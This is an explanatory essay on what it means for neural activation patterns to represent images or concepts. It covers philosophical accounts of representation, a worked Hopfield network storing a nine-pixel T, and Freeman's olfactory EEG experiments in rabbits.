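# Reading neural activation patterns as images, representations or concepts, and what such a reading commits one to

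## What an activation pattern is and what it takes to represent something

An activation pattern is a list of numbers that records how active each of many units in a neural network is at one moment. In a brain, the units are neurons, and the numbers are firing rates or some measurement that stands in for them. Neuroscientists and computer scientists usually interpret these patterns, describing them as a picture of what is in front of an animal, a map of a room, the concept of a dog, or sometimes a sentence or a belief. They then rely on these descriptions in further work. For instance, an engineer who tries to remove gender bias from a language model by editing its internal states assumes that some of those states are about gender.

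It is harder to settle whether such a description is true than whether it is convenient. Many cells track something without being about it. Beta cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar levels, with electrical activity much like that of neurons, but as Poldrack observes in *The physics of representation* (2020), few philosophers would accept that they represent blood sugar in the way brains represent the contents of thought. An account of representation therefore has to explain what distinguishes a state that represents something from one that merely responds to it.

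### How a network produces an activation vector

In most artificial networks the units form layers, and each unit receives the outputs of the layer before it. The unit multiplies every incoming value by a weight, which expresses the strength of that connection, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives the formula, which in simplified notation reads

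*a* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ)

Here the *x*'s are the incoming values, the *w*'s are the weights and *g* is the nonlinear function. A common choice for *g*, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the previous layer outputs 0.5, 2 and 1. A unit with weights 1, −0.5 and 0.25 has a weighted sum of 0.5 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.25, so it outputs 0. A second unit, with weights 2, 0.5 and −1, has a sum of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and outputs 1. If the layer has only these two units, its activation vector is (0, 1), which is the next layer's input. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums.

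A training algorithm sets the weights by measuring the error at the output and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce it. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activation vectors differ with every input. Mallory therefore distinguishes, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, between what a network stores in its weights and what its activation vectors carry. A vector of a thousand numbers also specifies a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of directions and distances among activations.

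A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Every layer then revises each token's vector, partly by using information from other tokens' vectors. Each token therefore has one vector per layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens that passes through 50 layers produces 50,000 vectors. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding divides the model into two systems at one of these vectors. The layers below it form an upstream system that produces the vector. The layers above it form a downstream system, which turns the vector into an output and is the only part of the model that could use it.

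The closest counterpart in a brain to a unit's value is a neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical impulses it emits in a given time. Layers have a rough counterpart in the brain's visual areas. Poldrack describes work by Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo, who trained many vision networks to name objects, without any brain data, and picked the best performer. They also recorded from the visual neurons of a monkey looking at the same images. Weighted sums of the network's activations predicted the neurons' firing, with early layers doing best for early visual areas and late layers for late ones. This is good evidence that the two systems organise visual input in similar ways, but it doesn't show what either of them represents. An experimenter can read every value in an artificial network, but in a brain can record only a sample of neurons or, with functional magnetic resonance imaging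 (fMRI), a blood-oxygen signal that reflects the activity of a whole block of tissue.

### Three descriptions of one state

In a frog, for example, cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, fire when a small dark object moves across the frog's view, and this firing drives the frog to snap at prey. One burst of firing can be described in at least three ways.

The energetic description covers how many impulses the cells emit, how much energy the burst uses, and whether the activity will spread or die away, but it doesn't mention prey. (Some artificial networks have an energy function, a formula that assigns a number of this sort to every state.) In a semantic description, the burst is about a worm on the left. This description can be wrong. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, mention studies in which frogs reportedly went after cardboard cutouts that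 shared only the general shape and movement of worms. A subjective description would cover what the burst is to the frog itself, including what it feels like, if it feels like anything.

One of these descriptions can be given without the others. A commenter on *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan's summary of her own book, points out that the frog's prey-catching process also has a purely physiological, thermodynamic or chemical description, and that calling it "prey-catching" already interprets it. A semantic description can also apply without a subjective one. People with blindsight report no visual experience in part of their field of view, but visual states that Baker and colleagues class as non-conscious representations can still affect their behavior.

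### Vehicle, content and the trouble with "feature"

Philosophers call the burst of firing the vehicle of the representation, and what it represents, a worm on the left, its content. On a map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the terrain. Only the vehicle has physical effects, because the frog's muscles receive the impulses and not what they represent. People refer to the content to explain why the impulses led the frog to catch food or a piece of cardboard.

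Interpretability research has blurred this distinction by using the word "feature" for both sides of it. Williams collects examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features, which makes a feature a part of the network, but in the same paper they used the word for things in photographs, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used it for properties of the input, like redness or a dog's snout, but also for directions in activation space. Recent work tends to use the word for the vehicle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. Even in that sense the word is loose, since it may refer to single neurons, linear directions or components of a circuit (*Causality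 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026).

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two lines of research that the ambiguous word "representation" can conflate. One concerns content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The other concerns the vehicle, such as whether a single unit or a direction across many units carries the representation. Someone can answer the question about the vehicle and still be wrong about the content.

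Vehicles are also hard to find. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), vehicles in trained networks are generally not individual neurons or even sets of neurons, and an analyst may first have to rotate the activation space so that each new axis mixes many units. Mallory adds that in language models the distances between activations may carry content beyond what the directions carry. One vehicle can also carry several contents at once. Harding's example is a vector that holds both the number of the nouns in a sentence and the sentence's whole grammatical structure. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies describe how experimenters studying brains repeatedly guess at a content, look for signals that correlate with it, and then revise their idea of the vehicle, perhaps from firing rate to timing, or from one cell to a population.

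### Images and concepts

A photograph of a street preserves relations, so whatever is to the left of the lamp post in the street is also to its left in the photograph. A network's state can preserve relations in the same way, whether or not it would look like a picture to anyone. Baker and colleagues note that philosophers call such a format iconic and machine-learning researchers call it equivariant. By contrast, the state for the concept "there is a cat" is most useful if it stays the same whether the cat is facing towards or away from the viewer, and even whether the cat is seen or heard.

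The contrast has a simple mathematical form. Let *s* be a scene, *h*(*s*) the activation vector it produces, and *T* a change to the scene, such as shifting everything to the left.

- An image-like state satisfies *h*(*T*(*s*)) = *T*′(*h*(*s*)), where *T*′ is a matching change in the activations.
- A concept-like state satisfies *h*(*T*(*s*)) = *h*(*s*).

To represent cats, an activation state has to stay the same when the cat turns round and change when a dog takes its place. Staying the same is not enough, because a unit stuck at zero does so however the input changes.

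In the early visual cortex, the preserved relations are visible on the tissue because neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the view. Elsewhere, the relations may hold only among the activation values, and then it matters whether anything depends on them. Mallory reserves the term structural representation for cases where some operation in the system uses the relations between vehicles. On his account, the attention heads of a language model qualify because they compute how closely one token's vector matches another's. An older recurrent network, which compresses its whole input into one running vector, has no such operation. A pattern can therefore resemble a scene without being an image for the system.

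Each format suits some tasks better than others. In an example from Poldrack, a grid of grey levels makes it trivial to find a picture's average brightness but hard to find the cat. A single network may also contain both formats. Baker and colleagues cite a vision network trained only to sort objects into categories. Researchers could still read an object's pose from the network's intermediate layers with a weighted sum, but not from its input or output. So "image or concept?" is a question about a particular layer and a particular kind of change.

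### Four aspects and three levels

Baker and colleagues sort the many definitions of representation by four aspects of an internal state:

- **Information**: the state depends statistically on something in the world.
- **Usefulness**: that information bears on the system's goals. To a rat looking for food in a maze, its own location is useful and the texture of the walls usually is not, unless the rat starts looking for a place to climb out.
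- **Usable format**: later stages can extract the information with the means they have. The usual stand-in for this is linear decoding, which asks whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough.
- **Actual use**: the state makes a causal difference to what the system does next.

The retina is their standard example of information without a usable format. The signals that leave the eye must contain the identity of the object in view, because the rest of the visual system has no other source for it. But this information is so entangled with lighting, angle and position that extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. It is a theorem that processing can preserve or lose information about the world but never add any, so by the measure of information alone, all the visual areas behind the eye would be at best superfluous. They contribute a change of format. Whether a format is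 usable, though, always depends on the decoder. The owner's brain is a decoder powerful enough for the retina, so one could say that a retina represents objects for that person and nobody else, much as an encrypted file is readable only to whoever holds the key.

Out of these aspects Baker and colleagues build three levels, each of which suits some research projects. They decline to rank them.

At Level 1, which treats representations as information, a state represents anything it depends on non-spuriously. People in machine learning ordinarily use the word this way when they call any hidden layer a representation of its input. By this standard, green leaves represent past sunlight. The standard also cannot account for mistakes. Someone wearing prism glasses for the first time reaches to the wrong side of a cup, but their visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, so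 the amount of information cannot show where the error lies. Correlation also does not single out one content. A cell in the primary visual cortex correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture, and at this level it plausibly represents all three. Imagined and hallucinated things are also hard to explain, because they are not there to correlate with.

Level 2, representations as usable, brings in the system's goals and the format of the information, which makes errors possible. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that a brain area responded identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Its activity would correlate with "face or outlet", and on that reading neither response could be an error. If a researcher assumes that the area's job is to spot other people, its response to an outlet is an error. But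 the researcher chose both the job and the decoder, and nothing at this level settles a dispute with a colleague who chooses different ones. A state can also be relevant and easy to decode yet have no effect on the system.

Level 3, representations as used, requires the pattern to have a causal effect. The standard example is area MT of the visual cortex. When a monkey has to judge which way a field of dots is drifting, interventions on MT change its decisions, and this evidence provides much of the support for the claim that MT represents the direction of motion. Such experiments are difficult in a brain because most interventions affect whole regions. They also don't settle exactly what is represented. Decades after the discovery of the frog's prey-detecting cells, researchers still disagree over whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving object". The effect must also be of the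 right kind, since a stroke would disturb the frog's aim without involving any content. Finally, the requirement excludes states that will matter only later, such as a phrase in a foreign language that someone has memorised by sound before learning what it means.

Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some marked a more demanding level for their thinking than for their publishing, and none did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits a habit the same paper describes. When a neuroscientist shows a correlation between firing and a stimulus, readers take it to imply that the rest of the brain uses the information.

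### Harding's criteria and the possibility of error

Harding works on artificial networks, where a researcher can measure and alter every unit, and proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as elements that most theories of representation share, not as a complete definition.

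The measure of information is I(*Z*;*h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z*|*h*), the amount by which knowing the activation vector *h* reduces uncertainty about the property *Z*. If a probe, a small decoder trained on activations, predicts *Z* well on new inputs, I(*Z*;*h*) must be above some threshold. A single vector is informative in this sense only relative to the other vectors the network could have produced and to some way of decoding them, which is why Harding ascribes the information to the whole set of vectors that a task produces.

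Testing whether a model uses the information in an activation pattern requires an intervention. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it relies on information about singular and plural, erasing only that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. A switch to 99 per cent "was" would show that the experimenter had changed something other than grammatical number.

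To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model adapted to classify sentences as grammatical or not, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that an activation marks "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation so that it marks a noun, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability. A network whose activations carry no information about parts of speech, by contrast, cannot misrepresent them.

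Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren (2026) apply to AI in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, shows why a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a state occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and one dark evening a horse triggers it. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represented "dog, or horse in bad light" all along, and it was correct. The same reasoning makes every other mistake count as correct. If a state is correct no matter what happens, its being correct or incorrect can't explain why the animal succeeds or fails. Such a state is only a correlate, like the pancreas cell. Correlates are also easy to find. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows as models get larger.

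The usual remedy is to tie content to function, meaning what the state is supposed to do. Older theories derived function from evolution, which would leave a language model with no contents. Nicholas Shea's version, which Landau and Keren favour, allows functions to come from learning and design too. This works well for image classifiers. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, and Poldrack argues that the network is clearly making an error, rather than correctly representing a disjunction such as "gibbon or altered panda", because we know exactly what its makers trained it to do. Harding notes that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that people then use them for tasks they weren't trained for, so it is less clear which task sets the standard of correctness. She stipulates one. Her criteria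 also apply to components of a system and leave open whether the system as a whole believes anything. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that something could have representations at all three of their levels and no mind.

### Realists, deflationists and eliminativists

Philosophers disagree about whether a state that passes such tests really has content. Realists hold that it has a determinate content that doesn't depend on anyone's explanatory interests. Deflationists hold that the state and its computations are real, but that its content is a gloss theorists add for some purpose. Eliminativists hold that nothing in the brain or the network represents anything, and that science should explain both without appealing to representation.

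Poldrack is a realist about representation in both brains and artificial networks. Egan, the leading deflationist, holds that the frog's state may mean fly, food or small dark moving thing, depending on whether the theorist wants to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival, or how the mechanism works. Mace and Roskies argue against this that content cannot be optional, because experimenters need it to find the vehicles. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that the deflationary views he examines either misdescribe scientific practice or amount to realism or eliminativism. Egan replied to a reader who raised a similar objection that scientists do start from a capacity they describe in terms of meaning, but their eventual explanation need not be in those terms.

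A realist and a deflationist could run the same experiments on the frog and predict the same snaps of the tongue, yet one might report that the cells represent flies and the other that they represent small dark things. If the realist is right, at least one of these reports is false, but both can be acceptable if Egan is right.

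## A network that stores pictures, described as energy and as image

The dispute about the frog is hard to settle partly because nobody has a complete account of how its cells work. We do have one for a kind of network that the physicist John Hopfield described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), because everything it does follows from a few lines of arithmetic. Hopfield wanted to show that many simple units acting together could produce a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. In his example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the full reference to a physics article.

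### The update rule and the energy

Every unit is connected to every other unit and has a value *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, but ±1 makes the arithmetic easier.) A pattern *p* is a list of such values. To store one, the builder sets the weight between units *i* and *j* to

*w*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ

so the weight is +1 if the two units agree in the pattern and −1 if they differ. No unit has a connection to itself.

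The network then updates one unit at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, *h*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ, where the sum runs over all the other units. It takes the value +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its old value if the total is zero. This continues until no unit changes any more.

The energy of a state is

*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ

with the sum over all *i* ≠ *j*, which counts every pair twice and explains the ½. A pair of units contributes −1 if the units stand in the relation their weight records and +1 if they don't. With one stored pattern, *E* is therefore the number of mismatched pairs minus the number of matched pairs.

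No update can raise *E*. The terms containing *s*ᵢ add up to −*s*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, and the update gives *s*ᵢ the same sign as *h*ᵢ, which minimizes their sum. The other terms don't change. Each flip lowers the energy by 2|*h*ᵢ|, and because the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

The proof requires weights to be the same in both directions and units to update one at a time. Two units joined by a weight of +1, with values +1 and −1, would swap values forever if they updated simultaneously. Real synapses needn't be symmetric, so Hopfield also simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights. Most runs still ended in a stable state, though some cycled or wandered within a small region.

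### A nine-pixel T

Take a 3 by 3 picture of the letter T, with black as +1 and white as −1:

■ ■ ■
□ ■ □
□ ■ □

Read row by row, this is the vector (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1). Nine units make 36 pairs, and at the stored picture all of them match, so *E* = −36. If the centre pixel is white by mistake, the eight pairs that include it mismatch and the other 28 match, which gives 8 − 28 = −20. With two wrong pixels, 14 pairs mismatch and 22 match, so *E* = −8. (The two wrong pixels still match each other.)

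| Wrong pixels | Energy | Number of such states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | −36 | 2 |
| 1 or 8 | −20 | 18 |
| 2 or 7 | −8 | 72 |
| 3 or 6 | 0 | 168 |
| 4 or 5 | +4 | 252 |

When the wrong centre pixel updates, the four other black pixels have weights of +1 to it and values of +1, so they contribute +4. The four white pixels have weights of −1 and values of −1, so they also contribute +4. The total is +8, so the centre turns black and the energy drops from −20 to −36. If a correct pixel had updated first, seven of the other pixels would have pushed it towards its present value and one towards the opposite, so it would have stayed the same. Because each update follows the majority in this way, the network restores the T from any state with up to four wrong pixels.

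### What the energy leaves out

With five or more wrong pixels, the network settles in the negative of the picture, a white T on black. The negative also has an energy of −36, because flipping every unit leaves each product *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ unchanged. Half of all possible starting states lead to it, although nobody stored it. Storing the negative would have produced the same weights, because (−*p*ᵢ)(−*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, so an engineer who inherited the network without notes could not find out which of the two pictures its builder had stored. Hopfield mentions this symmetry and calls it inessential, which is reasonable when studying recall but less so when asking what a state is about.

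Storing an X, or any other single nine-pixel pattern, instead of the T would give the same table, since the energy depends only on how many pixels are wrong. A reader can tell from the list of energies that the network holds one pattern and its negative, but not which pattern it is.

Someone who knows the energy of each individual state is better off, because the two lowest states are then the T's vector and its negative. But a vector of nine numbers isn't yet a picture. The top-left unit has a weight of +1 to its neighbour in the top row and also to the distant unit at the bottom of the stem, and no weight records how far apart two pixels are. If a screen fills in the nine values column by column, the T lies on its side. Other arrangements turn the same vector into an X or a plus sign, or into any of the 126 pictures with five black pixels. The nine values could just as well be someone's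 answers to nine yes-or-no questions. (Comparing networks only by the distances between their activations runs into similar symmetries, since reordering or flipping units changes no distance.)

By Mallory's standard for structural representation, the state is not an image for the network, because no operation in the network uses "left of" or "above". In a larger picture, a T that moves one pixel to the left still looks like a T to a person. In a network that stores only the original, the energy of the shifted T depends only on the number of wrong pixels, so the same number of errors at random places would give the same energy.

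### Three quantities called energy

*E* has no physical unit. It has the same form as the energy in the Ising model of a magnet, where the coefficients represent real interactions between atoms. In the preprint *Architecture of Information*, Parzhyn (2025) tries to unite the concepts of energy and information, and calls Hopfield's version "pseudo" energy because the weights come from correlations within the patterns, not from a physical force.

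People also use "energy" to mean the size of an activation vector, usually the sum of its squared values. In the T network this sum is 9 in all 512 states, while *E* ranges from −36 to +4. If white pixels are coded as 0, the T has five active units and its negative has four, but both are still equally deep minima of *E*.

Metabolic cost is the fuel or electricity that a system uses. A brain uses fuel to produce impulses, and the fMRI signal is an indirect sign of that fuel use. A computer simulating the T network uses about as much electricity checking a unit that stays the same as checking one that flips. It also keeps drawing power after *E* has stopped falling because, as Parzhyn points out, the network has no mechanism for halting itself.

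Landauer's principle sets a physical lower bound on the heat released by erasing one bit. The bound is *k*ᵦ*T* ln 2, where *k*ᵦ is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The T network takes 512 possible starting states to two end states. If all the starting states are equally likely, this erases eight bits and releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, whichever picture the network stores. Anyone proposing a theory that links consciousness to energy would have to specify which of these quantities they mean.

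An energetic measure can still carry information about something. Hopfield loaded 500 patterns into 100 units, far too many for any of them to be stable. The units still changed faster at first from an unfamiliar starting state than from one of the 500, usually by enough to tell the two apart. But he noted that only a further group of neurons, sensitive to average activity, could read this off, and without such a decoder the speed does not represent familiarity.

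### Several pictures in one network

To store several patterns, the builder adds up the weights that would store each one alone. When a network of *N* units is in one of the stored patterns, the input to each unit has two parts. That pattern pushes the unit towards its correct value with a strength of *N* − 1. The other patterns add interference, which for *n* random patterns has a typical size of √((*n* − 1)(*N* − 1)). With 100 units, the push is 99 and the interference is about 20 for five patterns and 37 for fifteen.

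Hopfield simulated networks of 100 units. Coding the units as 0 or 1 made the interference somewhat worse. When a network stored five patterns, they were almost always stable. When it stored fifteen, about half ended up with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15*N* patterns for *N* units.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated the storage limit for very large networks as 0.138*N* patterns, where *N* is the number of units, with at most 1.5 per cent of units wrong. Recall without any errors requires staying below *N*/(2 ln *N*). For 1,000 units, these limits are 138 patterns with small errors and about 72 with none. Beyond the storage limit, retrieval fails abruptly. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation*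 discusses simulations in which the results beyond this limit still somewhat resembled the stored patterns, but had too many errors to be useful.

These figures are for random patterns, but pictures of similar things are not random. When Hopfield stored two patterns that differed in only 10 of 100 units, they often fused into one. He expected earlier processing to recode the input before it was stored, in vision by extracting features. The units would then stand for features rather than pixels, and a stable state would be a combination of features, closer to a concept than to a picture.

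Storing several patterns also creates stable states that were not stored. In one test with 30 units and five patterns, about 85 per cent of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its negative, 5 per cent ended very near a stored pattern, and 10 per cent ended in stable states that Hopfield described as having "no obvious meaning". Amit and colleagues showed that some of these unstored states are mixtures of stored patterns. In the simplest mixture of three patterns, each unit takes the value that at least two of the three share, so for random patterns the mixture agrees with each of them at about three quarters of the units. By their formula, a network of 1,000 units with 20 stored patterns has roughly 10,000 stable mixtures of three, including those that contain negatives. Other states have no appreciable resemblance to any stored pattern, and Amit and colleagues call these truly "spurious".

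A mixture is a false memory, like a person's recollection of one birthday party that combines details from three, only if something determines what it would have to match to be true. Suppose a user enters a damaged picture of A and gets back a mixture of A, B and C. The network has failed to restore A, but a device can fail at its task without misrepresenting anything, as a camera with a jammed shutter does. The mixture's resemblance to A, B and C doesn't determine what it should match, because it doesn't single out any of them. If a user or a later stage treats every settled state as a record of something stored, then the mixture is a false record, and so is a truly spurious state. Otherwise, the mixture just carries information about three patterns, and a truly spurious state carries hardly any information about anything.

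The depth of an energy minimum doesn't reliably distinguish states that recall a stored pattern from spurious ones. In Amit and colleagues' calculation, when a network of *N* units stores between 0.051*N* and 0.138*N* patterns, the spurious states that resemble no stored pattern have lower energy than the states that recall one. For example, a network of 1,000 units with 100 stored patterns recalls them well, but its deepest minima resemble none of them.

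### Learning history, wiring and users

Something outside the energy function has to make the T network's state a picture of a T. The learning history is an obvious candidate, because the builder stored the T and not its negative. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) object to accounts that tie content to history. They argue that the past lies outside the system, so it can't play a causal role in it now. In their example of a row of falling dominoes, the second domino is enough to explain why the third falls, and saying that the second represents the first adds nothing to the explanation.

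The objection is harder to answer here than in the frog's case, where one could at least reply that evolution shaped the wiring, because storing the T and storing its negative produce identical weights. Still, a history can determine what counts as correct without causing anything in the present. A perfect forgery may be physically identical to a genuine banknote and buy the same goods, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from.

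Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya instead require that the system be able to detect its own mistakes. A person who takes a rope for a snake expects it to move or bite, and can find out that it does neither. The T network cannot check its result in this way, because it overwrites its input while settling and has nothing left to compare the result with. They argue that a feedforward classifier that labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old" also makes no mistake from its own point of view, since the wrinkles really are there. A requirement this strict would rule out many of the image classifiers whose errors Poldrack takes to be plain misrepresentations.

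The wiring determines the picture's layout, which the weights don't specify. If unit 1 receives its starting value from the top-left pixel of a camera and sends its final value to the top-left pixel of a screen, and the other units are wired to match, each of the network's nine numbers has a place in the picture, and +1 means black. If the builder had shuffled the camera wires and the screen wires in the same way before storing anything, the stored vector and the weights would probably be different, but the user would see the same T restored. But wiring alone doesn't distinguish a stored picture from its negative, because the camera can deliver either.

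A user can settle all of this by deciding how to read the output. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond suggests that scientists are often doing something similar when they use the word "representation". Someone who finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach would treat its signals as numbers or truth values, because arithmetic or logic then serves as a model of how its parts affect one another. Richmond thinks neuroscientists do the same with brains, and that one can explain why this works without first defining representation. If the finder instead came across the nine-unit network without its camera and screen, they could measure the weights and predict every change of state, and calling those states pictures would not improve the predictions.

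### An internal model read off the energy landscape

Physicists picture *E* as a landscape, with stable states at the bottoms of its valleys. Parzhyn is sceptical of this picture for Hopfield's network because the units follow the update rule and *E* merely illustrates the result. He would rather describe the weighted inputs as taking a vote. Yet he also suggests that the landscape could count as the system's internal model of the external world, because it comes directly from the samples the network has to memorise, whereas a multilayer network trained on its errors gets its weights by minimising those errors.

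The argument from the T still applies to this suggestion, which relies on where the landscape came from. The landscape doesn't preserve that, because the T and its negative produce the same one. The preprint's formula for the lowest energy, −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ, also works only if all the weights are positive. In the T network it gives +4, the highest energy in the table.

Parzhyn then proposes a different, self-organising system, which has detectors that measure properties of the outside world. The system builds a structure from these measurements and checks whether it has the same form as a stored one. Unrelated things can have the same form, so this check alone wouldn't settle what the model represents. The detectors connect the model to one thing rather than another. He adds that the interpretation of the energy in artificial systems depends on the tasks they are designed for. Both additions are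 reasonable, and both concern wiring and use, which the energy landscape doesn't contain.

### Content as a gloss or as an explanation

For the network on its own, the deflationary view looks right. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), which argues against this view, summarises its central argument as the claim that the mathematical function a mechanism computes is enough to explain the capacity in question. The T network takes each state to the closer of two vectors, and this function describes everything the network will ever do. Egan adds an ecological component, which covers the system's environment. Here it would include the facts that the units receive light from a camera and that the camera is usually pointed at imperfect copies of the stored letter. Together, the function and these facts explain why the screen so often shows the right picture, and the phrase "a memory of a T"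 would be the gloss on that explanation.

Shea replies that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation explains why it fails. The T network has no behaviour, but a larger network could store pictures of a bottle and a can, and control a sorting arm that chooses a bin according to the state the network settles in. If a dented can arrives and the network settles in the bottle state, the can goes into the wrong bin. Shea would say that the arm went wrong because the state represented a bottle and the object was a can. This explanation would also cover a machine with shuffled wires, or one built on different principles. Shea accepts that properties of the vehicle explain some failures instead, such as the effects of brain lesions, and the fusing of two similar patterns seems to be another such case.

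Egan can describe the same accident without mentioning content. The can's picture was closer to the bottle vector, and that vector drives the arm to the bottle bin. But to explain why this was a failure, she needs to say that the bin is for bottles and the object wasn't one. A realist will answer that steering the arm correctly only when a bottle is present is already much of what it means for a state to represent a bottle. At this point the two sides agree on nearly all the facts about the machine.

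As with the frog, they still disagree about whether those facts fix one content. If all the bottles in the plant are glass and have the same outline, the arm succeeds equally often whether the state is about bottles, outlines or glass. Egan, in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that Shea's account yields a single content only with the help of pragmatic considerations. She doesn't think this makes content arbitrary, and in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* she holds that theorists' interests supplement objective determinants of content rather than replace them. This seems correct for the sorting machine, since the plant's owners decided that the bin is for bottles. It is less obvious for an animal, whose needs don't depend on any theorist. Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, expects more than one account of what gives states their content, and recommends asking about particular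 successful models one at a time.

The deflationary view also depends on the computation being real, but a system's physical behaviour may not settle what it computes. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means true, and "or" if it means false. Shagrir raises such cases in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* and says that Egan has yet to show that her theory remains realist. The T network raises a similar question. We can say which vector it restores only after labelling its physical states +1 and −1, and the weights don't determine which state gets which label.

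## Odour patterns in rabbits and place cells in rodents

An animal has its own needs, so activity in its brain might have content that no theorist or owner assigned. The physiologist Walter Freeman spent more than thirty years studying the activity behind perception, much of it in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. In *A Physiological Hypothesis of Perception* (1981), he wrote that the brain's representations of the outside world exist in "transient bursts of energy that constitute the objective aspect of mental images". That sentence combines claims about energy, content and experience. Within about a decade, Freeman and Christine Skarda were arguing that physiologists could do without representations altogether.

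### A list of 64 amplitudes

*How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (Skarda and Freeman, 1987) reports the main experiments. Thirsty rabbits learned to lick when they smelled one odorant, which was followed by water two seconds later, and only to sniff at another, which was not. Each rabbit had a square grid of 64 electrodes, half a millimetre apart, covering about a fifth of the surface of its left olfactory bulb. The electrodes recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), a voltage that reflects the currents of thousands of cells. The researchers analysed 76 milliseconds of recording from each inhalation. They ran 18 sessions with each of five rabbits and took 120 samples per session, 10,800 in all.

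Within a sample, all 64 traces rose and fell together. The strength of this shared wave at each electrode identified the odour, so the activation pattern here is a list of 64 amplitudes. The wave's shape didn't identify the odour because, as *The Physiology of Perception* (Freeman, 1991) explains, it changed from sniff to sniff even when the odorant stayed the same. Skarda and Freeman split the recordings into several components and tried to classify the samples from each one. Only the amplitudes of the largest shared component worked, distinguishing the two odorants far above chance in four rabbits. The fifth rabbit had failed to tell the odorants apart, and the researchers couldn't distinguish them using its EEG either.

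No subset of electrodes held the information, and Freeman concluded that every neuron in the bulb takes part in every odour perception. Plotted on a grid, the amplitudes look like a contour map of hills and valleys. But Freeman doesn't claim that the hills correspond to parts or properties of the odorant, so the map isn't a picture of the odour in the way the state of the T network, which has a camera and screen, is a picture of a T.

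Skarda and Freeman also describe the bulb in terms of energy and attractors, which are states or rhythms that a system returns to after a small disturbance. Unlike Hopfield's network, which comes to rest in an attractor, the bulb of a waking animal never rests. Between breaths its activity is chaotic, meaning it looks random but follows deterministic rules. When the rabbit inhales, the bulb enters a higher-energy state in which each learned odour has its own attractor, a steady rhythm with a characteristic pattern of amplitudes. The odorant selects one of these attractors, much as a damaged picture selects one of Hopfield's stored patterns. The attractors disappear when the rabbit exhales.

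An unfamiliar odour produces an irregular burst with no consistent pattern. The regularity of the rhythm is therefore a fair guide to whether the rabbit has recognised an odour, but not to which one. The attractors are a hypothesis, supported mainly by a computer model whose output resembles real EEGs. The model requires certain cells in the outer bulb to excite one another, and Skarda and Freeman cite evidence both for and against this.

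### The same odorant with a different pattern

Freeman reports that each odorant produced the same map as long as the training stayed the same. When the researchers changed what followed an odorant, for instance by no longer giving water after it, the same odorant produced a different map. Freeman took this to show that the olfactory bulb helps to assign meaning to stimuli.

He calls the change striking, but Skarda and Freeman found that the change between stages of training amounted to only 7 per cent of the variance in the patterns between sessions with the same training. A small change can still be real, and it may matter to the animal. The maps were less constant than the popular account suggests, though, even when the training stayed the same.

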